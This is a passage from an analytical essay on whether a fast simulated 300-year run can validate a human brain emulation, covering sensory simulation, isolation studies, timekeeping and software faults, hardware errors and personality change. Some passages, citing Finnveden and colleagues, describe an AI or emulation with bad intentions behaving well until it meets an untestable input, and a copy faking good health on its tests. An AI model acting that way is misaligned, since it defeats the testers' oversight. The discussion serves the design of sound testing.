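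Some senses are harder to simulate than others. Realistic touch may need a thousand updates a second, which becomes one every microsecond in the fast run. A message takes about that long to get from one node of the LineShine supercomputer to the next, so the touch program would have to run very close to the brain program. Sandberg and Bostrom found no work on simulating smell or taste in virtual reality. A copy that couldn't taste its food for three centuries could well become miserable even if its synapses were simulated correctly.

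It is unclear how closely the simulated body must match the original person's. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the case for a close match: people's motor skills fit their own limbs and muscles, and their moods depend on their own hormones. But people lose limbs and organs without becoming someone else, and an emulated brain might adapt to a new body as it learns. The test copy should have the same body as the emulation in service, so testers don't need to settle this question. If the emulation will change bodies during service, some test copies should too.

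A mind can also rely on its body and world for some functions, such as memory. Choe, Kwon and Chung (2012), in *Time, Consciousness, and Mind Uploading*, demonstrated this with a game in which a small neural network moves left or right to catch two balls falling at different speeds. The network has to catch the fast ball first, and by then the slow one is often out of sensor range, so the network needs to remember where to go back to. Networks with no internal memory caught only about half the balls. When such networks could drop markers on the ground and detect them later, they caught over 90% after many generations of simulated evolution, as many as networks with internal memory.

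The successful network's memory was in the markers on the ground, so an examiner who looked only inside the network would find none. Without the markers, the network would presumably do badly again, even though it had not changed. People have memories of their own, so they depend less on their surroundings than this network did, but they also keep diaries and leave things by the door as reminders. If the simulation cleared such things away every night to save storage, a healthy copy could look forgetful. Choe and colleagues conclude that some important dynamics exist only in the loop between brain, body and environment, and that a successful upload may require scanning the body as well as the brain.

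### Work and things to learn

Hanson says that a virtual world for leisure can be anything its users like, but one for real work has to reflect the reality it represents. If the copy is an engineer, for example, the bridges it designs must be able to collapse. Work such as mathematics, programming and writing novels fits easily inside a computer, but laboratory science doesn't, because real mice won't grow a thousand times faster to match the copy's speed. A simulated laboratory can produce only results that follow from the rules its programmers put in, so a biologist could practise there but couldn't discover anything new about real mice.

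The simulated world can easily contain enough books. At a book a week, the copy would read fewer than 16,000 in 300 years, and people have already written far more than that. A realistic working life also needs other people, and it's harder to supply people who will tell the copy when it is wrong. The essay on the time chamber argues that researchers cut off from outsiders pursue ideas that lead nowhere and reinvent what other fields already know. Taking colleagues along only partly helps, it argues, because groups can share the same mistake. If a test copy spent its second century on a hopeless theory, examiners might conclude that its judgement had failed, even though an outside colleague could have corrected it in an afternoon. Hanson adds that in most jobs people learn mainly by watching and working with others.

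### Companions

The operators could fill the world with characters controlled by ordinary programs, such as language models. To hold a conversation at a speed-up of 1,000, each character would have to produce about 2,500 words a second, which is demanding but takes much less computation than simulating a brain. The larger worry is that the characters would have too little depth to stand in for people, just as a language model trained on a diary has too little to stand in for its writer. Such a character might be good company for an evening but start to contradict itself after forty years of marriage. It might also be too agreeable ever to challenge the copy's opinions.

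Emulated companions would solve this problem, but fifty neighbours would add about $65 billion in electricity, based on the earlier rough estimate of $1.3 billion per emulation over 300 simulated years. The neighbours would also be subjects themselves, and the operators would have obligations to them.

Simulated neighbours might not be reliable company, because they would probably run on the same untested brain model as the subject. If a fault in the model makes everyone suspicious by the age of 120, the subject may break down because the neighbours have become impossible to live with, or the whole village may become strange together without anyone in it noticing. But the operators could examine the neighbours too, so the extra money spent on simulating them would also buy more evidence. Fifty people in one village would not be fifty independent tests, however, because a single feud could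 ruin life for all of them.

The operators could save money by running each companion only when the subject is present. If each of the fifty appears for an hour a day, together they cost about as much as two full-time emulations. But each would live only 12.5 years while the subject lived 300, and would have done nothing between visits, and so would have no news. This might be acceptable for a dentist but hardly for a husband or wife, who would also see the subject age 24 years for each year of their own.

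### What poor surroundings do to people

Hanson expected an upload with no connection to the world to go crazy or attempt suicide, though he thought crude fingers, eyes or ears might be enough to make its life worth living. The human evidence comes from milder conditions, and the longest study cited here lasted about a year and a half.

That study was Mars-500, in which six men spent 520 days sealed in a mock spacecraft in Moscow. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014) reports on their sleep, activity and answers to weekly questionnaires. The crew slept more and moved less as the mission went on. Nobody left early and there were no major emergencies, but only two of the six showed no disturbance or distress. One reported symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks, though mostly too weak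 to count as even mild depression. Another developed persistent insomnia and accounted for 64% of the crew's lapses on an alertness test. A third man drifted onto a 25-hour day and a fourth split his sleep between night and daytime naps, so for 20% of the mission one or both of them were asleep while the others were awake, or awake while the others slept.

These figures may understate the distress. The man who reported depression had scored lowest on a questionnaire that measures how much people try to make a good impression, so some of the others may not have reported their troubles.

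Most of these reactions appeared early and persisted, so Basner and colleagues suggested that much shorter tests might reveal who is vulnerable. Bodily changes took longer to appear. *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* reports that a 105-day pilot for Mars-500 found no change in stress, stress hormones or sleep, while in the 520-day main study blood glucose rose from about the end of the first year. Marazziti, Russomanno and colleagues (2026), in *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain*, report that the stress hormone cortisol increased in the 520-day study but not in the 105-day one. A simulated world could seem good enough for months and still be doing harm. At a speed-up of 1,000, the copy would pass the 520-day mark in half a day of real time and still have 298 years to live through.

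*A review of alterations to the brain during spaceflight* describes brain scans of the Mars-500 crew that showed altered white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, which researchers attributed to the cramped space and lack of stimulation. Scans of people after a 14-month Antarctic expedition showed less grey matter in parts of the frontal lobes and in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. *Reduced vagal modulations of heart rate during overwintering in Antarctica* lists the hardships of an Antarctic winter, including monotony, separation from family, lack of privacy, no clear line between work and leisure, and seeing the same few people every day. A simple test world would probably have all of these problems.

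Evidence from solitary confinement is less precise. *Neuroanatomical and neurochemical effects of prolonged social isolation in adult mice* explains that few studies have measured how isolation affects the size of the human brain, partly because truly informed consent is hard to get from prisoners. Marazziti and colleagues write that severe sensory restriction commonly leads to anxiety, depression or even hallucinations in prisoners and some other groups, but they stress that the outcome depends on how long it lasts, on the person, and on whether the person chose it. In one experiment they describe, after ten hours alone, volunteers' brains responded to pictures of social contact much as they respond to food after a fast. Yet people who choose to float in a dark, silent tank for up to several hours often come out less anxious.

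So a poor simulated world could easily cause a breakdown that real use would not. Some of the remedies are easy. David Dinges, one of the Mars-500 researchers, said in Penn Today's *Sleep-wake cycles on a 520-day trip to Mars* (2013) that a spacecraft has to be a psychological and behavioural home as well as being well engineered, and the team recommended lighting that imitates Earth's. Simulating a sunrise takes almost no effort, but variety and good company are much harder to provide.

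If a copy deteriorates, testers can move a duplicate into a richer world and see whether it improves. Marazziti and colleagues report that cortisol rose during Antarctic expeditions and returned to normal at the end. If the duplicate recovered in the same way, its earlier surroundings probably caused the decline. If it didn't, testers still wouldn't know the cause, because years of hardship can do lasting harm to a healthy mind.

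### Breakdowns that a calm world would hide

A pleasant world can also mislead testers, by making a copy seem calmer than it would be in real danger. *Brains in space* points out that laboratory studies of isolation lack the complexity, unpredictability and risks of real expeditions. Mars-500 could not reproduce a threat to life, since the crew knew they were in Moscow and were free to stop. A copy that knows its floods and fires are staged may stay calm for the same reason. The operators could make the danger seem real only by deceiving the copy, which is both a moral and a practical problem.

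Another experiment by Choe and colleagues shows how an easy test can hide a weakness. They evolved small networks to balance a pole on a moving cart and selected 127 that kept it upright for at least 5,000 steps. They then measured how predictable each network's internal activity was and gave the ten most and ten least predictable a harder task, in which the pole started at a steeper angle. The predictable networks mostly coped, but the others lost most of their performance. Nobody knows whether the same measure would be useful in a human brain, where very regular activity can be a sign of a seizure. But if emulations differ in a similar way, an hour under difficult conditions might reveal a weakness that three uneventful centuries would not.

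Finnveden and colleagues suggest that institutions test AI systems in high-stakes situations, such as a crisis in which the system plays a pivotal part, much more often than in ordinary ones. An emulation that will run a hospital should likewise face epidemics and power cuts in the test, even if this makes the simulated century less typical.

### Inputs that nobody can produce in advance

The operators can't put everything into the simulated world. Finnveden and colleagues note that testers cannot feasibly generate some inputs, and that a system with bad intentions could behave well until it recognised one of them. One of their examples is the factors of a certain enormous number, which anyone can check by multiplication but no tester knows how to find. A treacherous emulation could therefore wait for an input that only the real world could provide.

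They also include any large input that unfolds over a long time and would take a lot of computation to simulate. This matters more for an honest emulation, because many of the things that change people are long histories, such as a partnership that sours after eighty years. A fast run can produce a history of that length, and no shorter test can. But each history takes as much computation as the run itself, and there are far too many to try. If a life can take just ten different courses in each decade, there are 10<sup>30</sup> possible lives of 300 years.

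A test built today can't contain the discoveries and upheavals of future centuries. Someone in 1726 preparing a mind for the next 300 years could have staged famine, plague and religious war, but not nuclear weapons or the internet. Running the simulation faster doesn't help, because it doesn't speed up events in the outside world. Emulated inhabitants could make some discoveries, particularly in mathematics and philosophy, which need little besides thought. But their ideas would still come from one small society, and they could learn nothing about nature beyond what the programmers had built into the simulation.

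### How far do varied worlds help?

Operators could reply that they don't need to predict the future if they test the copy in enough different worlds. Finnveden and colleagues describe an extreme version of this as an analogy for testing AI. Testers with unlimited copies of a person could have the copies talk to thousands of different partners, in stressful and relaxing settings. They could give some copies drugs and leave others in various environments for years. Finnveden and colleagues think this alone should give an excellent understanding of the person's goals and behaviour.

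This is a good reply, partly because new kinds of events often affect people in familiar ways. People in 1726 could not have imagined a computer programmer losing a job to a machine, but they knew what it was like for a skilled worker to become useless. If copies have coped with bereavement, poverty, betrayal and the collapse of their deepest beliefs, in many combinations, a future upheaval that hurts people in one of these ways is less of a threat.

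Testing a mind in harsh worlds also doesn't require a full run for each one. The operators could take a checkpoint at age 200 and start 500 copies from it, each facing a different crisis for one year. That adds 500 simulated years to the original 300, whereas 500 complete lives would take 150,000. At a speed-up of 1,000, each crisis year lasts under nine hours, and the copies can run in parallel if there is enough hardware. Some copies would have to run for longer, because the harm from grief or disillusionment can take years to appear.

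The reply fails when something affects the emulation in a way that none of the simulated worlds included. Future engineers might learn to merge two emulated minds, or find a method of persuasion that works on almost everybody. Neither is much like a bereavement or a war. A thousand successful runs allow an estimate of the risk in the kinds of worlds the operators thought to build, but not in other kinds, and more runs in the same kinds of worlds don't change that.

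The operators can wait for some discoveries to happen before testing how copies respond to them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest showing important new information to a few copies and testing them before passing it on to the rest. At a speed-up of 1,000, a test copy could live with the news for ten years in less than four days. But someone must be able to keep the news until then from the emulation in service, which may learn of an upheaval large enough to matter before the test ends.

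## How old is an emulation?

An emulation has several ages that can diverge, and different faults depend on different ones. When operators report that a copy stayed well until the age of 300, they mean 300 years of simulated time. The machines running it may be four months old, and the program may have restarted yesterday. One number is enough for a person because calendar age, bodily age and experience stay close together.

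### Six measures of age

Calendar time since creation runs from the day the operators first start the emulation. Simulated time is how much biological time was simulated to reach its present state. The number of update steps measures how much work the computers have done. Experienced duration is how much time the emulated person has lived through from their own point of view. Time since the last reset runs from when the operators last restarted the program, and the age of the hardware runs from when the machines were new.

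Suppose an emulation starts on new machines and runs in real time for a year. The operators then pause it for two years, with the machines switched on and the program loaded. Next they run it at a speed-up of 100 for six months, which adds 50 simulated years. Something goes wrong near the end, so they restore a checkpoint from simulated year 21. Finally, they move the emulation to new machines and run it in real time for another year.

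| Measure | After the first year | After the pause | After the fast run | After the restore | After the move and final year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time since creation | 1 year | 3 years | 3.5 years | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |
| Simulated time | 1 year | 1 year | 51 years | 21 years | 22 years |
| Update steps computed | 0.3 trillion | 0.3 trillion | 16.1 trillion | 16.1 trillion | 16.4 trillion |
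| Experienced duration | 1 year | 1 year | 51 years | 21 years remembered, 51 lived | 22 years remembered, 52 lived |
| Time since the last reset | 1 year | 3 years | 3.5 years | 0 | 1 year |
| Age of the hardware | 1 year | 3 years | 3.5 years | 3.5 years | 1 year |

On the last day, this emulation is 1, 4.5, 22 or 52 years old, depending on how its age is counted. If the person was 40 when scanned, the simulated and experienced figures would increase by 40 years, but the others would not change. The experienced figures assume that a simulated year always feels like a year, which philosophers dispute.

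Restoring the emulation from a checkpoint removes 30 years from its memory, but the computers did simulate those years, and somebody presumably lived through them. A copy started this morning from a checkpoint at age 300 has existed for a few hours but remembers centuries.

### Does a fast year feel like a year?

People who write about uploads usually assume that a copy running at 1,000 times real time lives a full subjective year in under nine hours. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose the principle that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, so the same computation run in half the time produces the same amount and quality of experience. They measure duration as wall-clock time multiplied by speed, which for an emulation is simulated time. They also hold that two runs of the same program contain twice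 as much experience as one, so they would presumably count the 30 erased years as real experience.

Subjective time is harder to define. In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), Mogensen distinguishes judged duration, a belief about how much time has passed, from felt duration, the conscious experience of time passing at some rate. Someone who is in pain for six minutes but always believes it was five has still had six minutes of pain. Mogensen then examines two theories of what felt duration consists of.

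According to one theory, time seems slow when people notice that their thoughts are running fast compared with events around them. This could explain why a student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. In a sealed fast run, the brain and its world speed up together, so the copy's thoughts keep their usual pace relative to events and time should not seem slow.

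The other theory divides experience into separate frames, like a film, and counts each frame as one unit of subjective time. Some people watching a spinning disc in steady light see it turn backwards, as wheels do in films, which suggests that vision also takes samples. One experiment that Mogensen describes suggests that frames last about 450 milliseconds, while other researchers link them to a brain rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles a second. Three hundred simulated years would contain about 21 billion frames at 450 milliseconds each, or 95 billion at 10 frames a second. Neither number depends on the computer's speed, because the frames follow the simulated brain activity.

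Both theories therefore suggest that time would feel normal to a fast copy. But Mogensen denies that a pain is worse just because it feels longer. On the first theory, for instance, a pain would then get worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts sped up relative to outside events, and he sees no reason why that should matter.

Mogensen also answers an argument that many people find persuasive. In this thought experiment, engineers record all of a woman's neural activity from birth to death and replay it in a computer, once in under an hour and once over decades. If every replay feels the same to her, each should be an equally good life, and clock time should be irrelevant. Mogensen replies that saying the lives feel the same requires deciding which moments of one to compare with which moments of the other. The lives are very different if their moments are matched by clock time, and matching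 them by subjective time assumes what the argument is supposed to prove.

Allowing any matching between moments doesn't help. A mind with almost no memory might feel a constant pain for one second or for two. Each moment *t* of the shorter pain would exactly match moment 2*t* of the longer one, so by this standard the two experiences would be indistinguishable, even though the longer one is surely worse.

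A defender could instead say that the replays perform the same computation, and that the mathematical theory of computation doesn't specify how long a step takes. Mogensen thinks this reply mistakes a gap in the theory for a fact about minds. Real thinking takes place in time, so a description that omits time is probably incomplete.

Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, argues that a stretch of experience has no built-in felt length. In his view, experience is a series of short episodes, each of which can present events as lasting a certain time, but nothing adds up their lengths. All that remains is how long an experience seems to have lasted when the person looks back on it. He also rejects measuring felt length by the amount of information passing through the mind, because closing your eyes greatly reduces that amount without making time seem to speed up.

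Lee admits that his view has awkward consequences. The apparent length of a pain can change depending on when someone looks back on it, and a person may have no impression of its length at all. An emulation's own impression is therefore a poor measure of its age. An emulation that has lost most memories of its first two centuries may feel about 100 years old.

The test doesn't require settling what felt duration is, because the same program with the same inputs behaves identically at any speed. The answer does matter for how much good or bad experience the run contains, and so for whether the run is cruel.

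### Sleep, skipped steps and repeated lives

Even ordinary sleep makes experienced time shorter than simulated time. If a copy spends six hours of every day in dreamless sleep, 300 simulated years contain only 225 years of experience. The operators should still simulate the sleep, because the copy needs it.

Mogensen considers the possibility that waking life also has gaps, with brief flashes of consciousness separated by unnoticed periods of unconsciousness. If a flash lasts *x* milliseconds and a gap *y*, closing all the gaps could increase experience per hour by at most a factor of 1 + y/x. Nobody knows *x* or *y*, and he regards the gaps themselves as conjecture.

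The number of update steps measures an emulation's age well only if every step covers the same amount of simulated time. Some simulators save computation by updating a neuron only when a spike reaches it. A year with little neural activity then takes fewer updates than a year with a lot, so two copies with the same number of updates could have lived for different lengths of simulated time.

More radical shortcuts raise the question of whether a simulated life has to be computed in full to happen. *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, an essay by a computer scientist, takes an example from Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children*.

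*Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?* uses the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Such a grid can in principle carry out any computation, including an emulation.

The program Hashlife runs Conway's Game of Life very quickly. Influence spreads at most one cell per step, so for several steps the middle of a large square depends only on that square. Hashlife computes the future of the middle once, stores the result, and looks it up whenever an identical square appears. Parts of the grid can therefore jump ahead many steps without the program computing each one, and two cells at a distance *n* can be up to *n* steps apart in time.

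The essay argues that a person living in the grid couldn't notice any of this, because the rules of their world haven't changed. But if skipping a thousand steps is harmless, it's hard to say why a program that could predict the final state shouldn't jump straight to it. If it did, it's doubtful that anyone would have lived at all. One reader replied that a program simulates an event only if it returns some information about it, and a jump to the end returns none about the years in between.

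A correct shortcut would be very useful for the fast-run test. It would produce the same copy at age 300, and examiners could learn just as much from it, whether or not anyone had experienced the three centuries. But Hashlife is fast because the same small patterns keep recurring, so it can reuse stored results. A brain with billions of neurons and constantly changing synapses would almost never return to an earlier state, so there would be few results to reuse.

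The essay also describes Time Warp, a method that lets processors run ahead without waiting for one another. If a processor receives a message that should have affected a period it has already computed, it goes back and computes that period again. The final result is the same as in an ordinary run, but a simulated person might suffer the same injury twice, or die and then return to life when the program goes back. As with the restored checkpoint, the computers would have run more steps than the person's history contains.

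### Counters and clocks

A fault in the program's timekeeping can take years to appear. A 300-year run takes about 95 trillion update steps, but a 32-bit counter can hold only about 4.3 billion values, so it overflows and returns to zero after five simulated days. If the program has scheduled a spike for a step just before the overflow and checks for it just after, it may deliver the spike five days late or not at all. A 64-bit counter would not overflow for 58 million simulated years.

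At a speed-up of 1,000, the shorter counter overflows after seven minutes of wall-clock time, so even a careless tester should notice. Other clock errors take much longer to show. Suppose a program keeps time in seconds by adding 0.0001 to a double-precision number at every step. As the total grows, the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow too, and after about 272 simulated years the nearest available increase is 0.00009918. From then on the clock runs 0.8% slow, and a learning rule that uses it to time the gaps between spikes will get them wrong. A fast run would reach this fault in its hundredth day. (Counting steps in whole numbers avoids it.)

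In 1991, a similar rounding error kept an American missile battery in Saudi Arabia from tracking an incoming Iraqi missile, which killed 28 soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by auditors for the US Congress, traces the error to the battery's computer, which counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to a fraction using only 24 bits. This introduced an error of about one part in a million, so the clock was wrong by 0.0034 seconds after one hour and by 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours. The radar used the time to decide where to search next for a fast-moving target, and after 100 hours it was searching 687 metres from the right place.

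The designers had expected the system to run for only a few hours at each location. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data showed a loss of accuracy after eight hours, but Army officials assumed that other users didn't run their systems that long. They warned users about very long run times without saying how long was too long. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock to zero in about a minute and a half. The corrected software reached the base the day after the attack.

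The Boeing 787 had a fault that took longer to appear. According to a rule from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), published in the Federal Register (2015), a counter in each of the aircraft's generator control units overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, and the unit then shut itself down into a safe mode. If the crew had switched on all four main units together, all four would fail together, and the aircraft could lose all its alternating current in flight. Four units gave no protection, because they ran the same software from the same starting time. (A signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second overflows after 248.6 days, though the rule doesn't give the counter's size.)

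Boeing found the fault in laboratory testing. The FAA first ordered airlines to switch the power off at least every 120 days. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (FAA, 2018) replaced that order with a requirement to install new software.

A fast-run test could easily miss a fault like Boeing's, because speeding up the mind doesn't speed up a counter that tracks real time. If the computer system contains such a counter, the copy can run through three simulated centuries in 110 days without trouble, and the emulation in service can still stop in its ninth month. To catch the fault, the operators would have to leave the machines running for longer or start the counters close to their limits.

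### Software that ages

Programs can also deteriorate gradually without any change to their code, which engineers call software ageing. A program may fail to release memory it no longer needs, leave files locked, or accumulate rounding errors. *A workload-based analysis of software aging, and rejuvenation* proves that, in a mathematical model of such a system, the failure rate settles at a constant level if nothing leaks and keeps rising if leaks accumulate.

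The same thing happens on the kind of hardware an emulation might use. *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems* (2026) examined programs that run language models on graphics processors. Over 36 hours, every installation's memory use grew by tens of kilobytes an hour. How highly optimised the software was didn't predict the size of the leak, which appeared to come from the supporting software around the model.

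At 50 kilobytes an hour, such a leak would reach 131 gigabytes over 300 years in real time. If the leak depends on wall-clock time, the 110-day run would leak only 131 megabytes, which the operators might not notice, but if it depends on the amount of work done, the run would leak the full 131 gigabytes. The operators therefore need to know what causes a leak before they can tell whether the test covers it. A 36-hour measurement also can't show whether the growth would continue for years.

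The standard remedy is to restart the program before it fails. Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995), in *Software rejuvenation*, define rejuvenation as stopping a program in an orderly way and immediately restarting it from a clean internal state. They intended it for both long computations and servers that should run permanently. Garg, Huang and colleagues, in *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation*, combine it with checkpoints, so that a long computation has fewer failures and can recover from those that occur.

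This method suits emulations well because the operators can save the mind, restart the program and load the mind again without the emulated person losing any memories. But a restart can't remove anything in the saved copy, so if the program has already damaged a synapse, the damage will remain. The mental rigidity that Hanson expects in old emulations would also survive a restart, because it would be part of the mind.

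A fast run also can't match the restart schedule of ordinary service in every respect. Suppose the emulation in service will restart once a month. If the test copy restarts once a calendar month, it lives 83 simulated years between restarts, so faults that depend on simulated time have far longer to build up than in service. If it restarts once a simulated month, it restarts every 44 minutes, which leaves almost no time for a slow leak that grows with real time to develop. The operators could restart the main test copy every simulated month and run another copy at ordinary speed for a few months to look for leaks.

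### Wear on the machines

An emulation that lives for 300 years will outlast many computers. If its owners replace the chips every five years, it will use 60 sets, most of them not yet designed when the test is run. The test can at most show how the emulation runs on the machines available at the time.

Even that evidence depends on how the operators achieve the speed-up. If a real-time run needs *N* chips, they could run 1,000 times faster by using *N* chips that are each 1,000 times faster, or 1,000 times as many ordinary chips. The second option ignores communication delays, which would limit the speed-up. A chip-year is one chip running for one year.

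| Run of 300 simulated years | Wall-clock time | Chip-years | Longest use of any chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| *N* ordinary chips in real time | 300 years | 300*N* | 300 years, if none need replacing |
| *N* chips, each 1,000 times faster | 110 days | 0.3*N* | 110 days |
| 1,000*N* ordinary chips | 110 days | 300*N* | 110 days |

The run on extra chips has as many chip-years as the slow run, but this makes them equivalent only for failures that occur at random, regardless of a chip's age. With the 20,000 processors that Schons estimates for the simplest human-scale model, and an assumed failure rate of one in a hundred per year, the slow run would have 60,000 failures in three centuries and the run on faster chips would have 60. The run on extra chips would have 60,000 in 110 days, or one every 2.6 minutes. That would make it an excellent test of whether the system can recover from breakdowns,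 provided it could make any progress.

Neither fast run tests for wear-out, the rise in chip failures with age. Similarly, watching a thousand 20-year-olds for four months gives more than 300 person-years of observation but almost no information about old age. Engineers can study wear separately by testing chips at high temperatures, as they do for other electronics. If an emulation's owners replace its chips regularly, wear is mostly an expense. It threatens the mind only if an ageing chip starts to produce wrong results before it is replaced.

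### Errors that nobody notices

When a chip stops working, the operators know about it and can go back to the last checkpoint. A silent error, in which a chip returns a wrong result without warning, is more dangerous because the emulation keeps running on the wrong result.

Silent errors accumulate at different rates depending on their cause. If stray radiation changes stored digits, the number of errors depends on how much memory is in use and for how long. If a faulty circuit gets certain sums wrong, the number depends on how often the program does those sums. Running the same program on chips 1,000 times faster would therefore produce nearly as many circuit errors as a slow run, if the circuits had the same fault, but perhaps only a thousandth as many radiation errors.

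Many of these errors would do no harm. One wrong voltage changes the exact future of a chaotic brain, but so does the brain's own noise. A wrong value in a long-lived synapse matters more, and a wrong value in a constant that every neuron uses could change the whole person. Checkpoints copy whatever is in memory, so such an error would also spread to every duplicate made afterwards.

The operators can't rely only on the machines' own error reports. Dell's *NVIDIA H100 GPU nvidia-smi output reports incorrect aggregate SRAM correctable value* describes a widely used graphics processor that sometimes reported 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 corrected errors in one type of memory. That is the largest number a 64-bit counter can hold, and Dell attributes it to a miscalculation. A number that high is easy to recognise as wrong, but operators could mistake a counter stuck at zero for a sign that the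 memory had no errors.

Error correction can deal with most random errors. Finnveden and colleagues explain that the simplest method is to store several copies of the data and trust the majority. More efficient codes need only a fixed proportion of extra storage to make the chance of an error as small as desired, provided the message is long enough. To protect a calculation, engineers can split it into parts, run each part on several machines, and pass on the most common answer.

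Suppose three machines each get one update step in a million wrong, a deliberately pessimistic rate, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least two are wrong at the same step is about 3 × (10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>2</sup>.

| Machines doing each step | Chance of no correct majority at a step | Expected number of such steps in 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 95 million |
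| 3 | 3 × 10<sup>−12</sup> | About 280 |
| 5 | 10<sup>−17</sup> | 0.001 |

A few extra machines therefore greatly reduce the risk of error. Finnveden and colleagues note that the number of machines has to grow only with the logarithm of the length of the calculation to keep the overall risk constant. The remaining failures would usually be visible, because two random errors would rarely produce the same wrong state. The operators could then restart from the last state on which the machines agreed.

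In a fast run, the machines couldn't compare results after every step, because a message between them takes longer than a step. They could compare a short summary of the whole state once per simulated second, or once per millisecond of wall-clock time. Every machine would have to do its arithmetic in exactly the same way, since otherwise the summaries would differ even when nothing was wrong. By Bostrom and Shulman's rule, three complete runs would contain three times as much experience as one, so protecting a 300-year life this way might mean creating 900 years of experience.

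Finnveden and colleagues stress that these methods work only for discrete numbers and largely independent errors. The first condition rules out analogue hardware such as BrainScaleS. The second means that copies of the checkpoints in one building wouldn't protect against a fire there, though distant copies would.

Shared software mistakes are harder to guard against. Boeing's four control units would have produced matching outputs until they all shut down. Three machines with the same faulty learning rule would likewise match at every step while the emulated person slowly got worse. Engineers could have separate teams write three different programs from the same description of the brain. But chaos would soon make the three brains diverge, so majority voting could no longer identify the correct state. Even a statistical comparison of the three lives would miss any mistake in the shared description.

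## How would testers tell damage from ordinary change?

A faulty learning rule can slowly damage an emulated person even while all the machines give the same results, so testers have to look for changes in the person. This is difficult because healthy people change too. A woman of 80 who is calmer and less sociable than she was at 20 is probably not ill, and nobody knows what a healthy person of 300 would be like. The longest verified human life was Jeanne Calment's, at 122 years and 164 days (Saunders, 2026, *This is the oldest person in the world alive today*). A copy of a 40-year-old would pass that age about 82 simulated years into a 300-year run. After that, testers could compare it only with its own past and with other copies.

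### Testing the network and the person

Linssen and Koene recommend testing an emulation at two levels. At the network level, testers use the kinds of statistics neuroscientists use to compare simulations, such as firing rates, correlations and synchrony. They also look for recurring patterns of spikes and test how the network responds to stimuli. There is no simple way to compare two systems this complex, so each measure contributes only part of an overall score.

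A gradual rise in synchrony might reveal unstable learning years before the copy behaved oddly. But learning the violin also changes how neurons fire together, and Linssen and Koene point out that there is no general way yet to decode what spikes mean. Network measures are therefore better for detecting change than for judging whether it is bad.

At the level of the person, testers would use standard psychological tests. The N-back task, for example, tests working memory by having the copy watch a series of letters and respond whenever one matches the letter a set number of places earlier. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures how flexibly people change strategy when the feedback changes, so it would help detect the rigidity that Hanson expects in old emulations. Other tests cover planning, language, dexterity, personality and understanding of other people. Testers could also add questions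 about private memories and problems from the person's own profession.

The emulation should match the original, so a higher score isn't necessarily better. If the original was dyslexic, Linssen and Koene would expect the emulation to be dyslexic too. An unexplained improvement on the first day would therefore be a warning sign, though after a century it might be the result of practice.

The tests need checking as well. Linssen and Koene suggest splitting a test in half to see whether the two halves agree, and designing it to detect people who exaggerate or fake their answers. A copy that wants to keep running has a reason to fake good health. Linssen and Koene also warn that scores can mislead when the person tested comes from a different culture than the people used to calibrate the test. After two centuries in a small simulated society, a copy would be culturally different from everyone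 alive. Cheaply made emulations might also develop mental disorders that don't exist in nature, and a test designed around known illnesses could miss them.

Researchers have no agreed standard for judging emulations, even over short periods. Zanichelli and colleagues describe ZAPBench, one of the most advanced benchmarks, in which a model receives 10 seconds of recorded brain activity from a larval zebrafish and predicts the next 30. A 300-year run is about 300 million times as long as that prediction. The proposed embodied Turing test would check whether a virtual animal behaves like a real one in new surroundings, but nobody has fully developed it. For human brains, Zanichelli and colleagues warn that matching behaviour alone can't confirm that an emulation reproduces the underlying mechanisms.

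Their scale for rating models has four levels of learning: none, seconds, days and years. A copy that learned normally for five years and then stopped could reach the same top level as one that kept learning for 300 years. Human data would not help testers much in distinguishing the two. In every species they surveyed, recordings of brain activity are at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than a lifetime. The most intensive human brain-scan datasets reach 200 hours per person, about one part in 3,500 of an 80-year life, and the scans can't show single neurons. Even if testers recorded every spike in the copy over 300 years, they would have almost no data from a living brain to compare them with.

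### How much do healthy people change?

Psychologists have followed people's behaviour for much longer than their neurons. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight long-running studies of 166,971 people in four countries to estimate how the average level of each Big Five personality trait changes between the ages of 15 and 90. The changes are given in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ. About two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. The last column below assumes the same rate continues for 300 years.

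| Trait | Average change from 15 to 90 | Same rate for 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.78 | −3.1 |
| Openness | −0.54 | −2.2 |
| Neuroticism | −0.40 | −1.6 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.48 | +1.9 |
| Agreeableness | +0.22 | +0.9 |

A fall of 3.1 standard deviations would make an average person less outgoing than 99.9% of people today. An examiner who met such a copy might well suspect damage, although it had only continued a normal trend. Testers can't assume that the trend would continue for so long, since it isn't steady even within a human life and some of it may come from bodily ageing, but they also can't assume that it would stop at 90.

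Even the normal direction of change depends on whom researchers study and when. Atherton, Sutin and colleagues (2021), in *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife*, followed 1,110 adults of Mexican origin for up to 12 years and found small average decreases in all five traits, including the two that rise in the table.

Averages also hide how much individuals change relative to one another, which can be measured by the correlation between their early and later scores. A correlation of 1 means the early scores predict the later ones perfectly, and 0 means they are no help. Over 12 years, Atherton and colleagues found correlations between 0.66 and 0.80. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) cites a study of Harvard graduates in which the correlations had fallen to between 0.19 and 0.38 after about 45 years.

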